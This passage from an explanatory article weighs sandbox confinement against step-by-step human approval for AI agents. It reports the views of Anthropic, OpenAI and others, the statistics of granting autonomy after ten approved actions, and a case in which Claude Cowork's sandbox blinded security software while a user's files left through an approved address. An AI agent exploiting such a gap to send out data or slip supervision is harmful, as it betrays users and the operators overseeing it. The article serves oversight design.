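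Operators do extend access in this way. A year before publishing its article on containment, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine. Anthropic argues that the benefits of deployment have grown too, so wider access can be worth the risk. Judging whether it is worth the risk still depends on knowing how often the controls fail together.

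### Does strong confinement justify less supervision?

Anthropic argues that a tight boundary can replace human approval of each step, because the boundary applies to every action, while people who face many approval requests stop reading them carefully. The company offers a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended. On this view, operators should focus on limiting what the agent can reach, then let it work.

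OpenAI puts more weight on checks within the boundary. It argues that no single layer can determine that an action is safe, with isolation containing the agent's programs, rules at the bank or database enforcing limits, and human approval settling ambiguous cases. Anthropic's experience supports part of this view. Claude Cowork's virtual machine kept security software from seeing inside it, and a user's files still got out through an approved address. An operator who relaxes supervision because of a sandbox may therefore be less likely to notice when the sandbox fails.

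An agent's good record inside the boundary is limited evidence that it can safely act alone. Taneja and Weber criticise the common practice of letting an agent act alone after ten approved actions, which is also their own product's default. Ten successes in a row can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as 25.9%. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 successes in a row. Even then, people approved each of those actions, so the record doesn't show how the agent would perform without supervision.

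The two positions conflict less if operators decide how much supervision each action needs. OpenAI recommends looking at the worst effect an agent can complete before someone else has to make a decision. Podala Narasimha proposes a similar scale for live systems, in which agents may read data and propose changes on their own, need approval to make changes directly, and may never delete anything. A coding agent that works on a disposable copy of a project, with no network connection or passwords, can run all night because its owner can inspect the result in the morning and discard it if necessary. The invoice agent needs closer supervision even in an equally strong sandbox, because the sandbox has to let its payments through.
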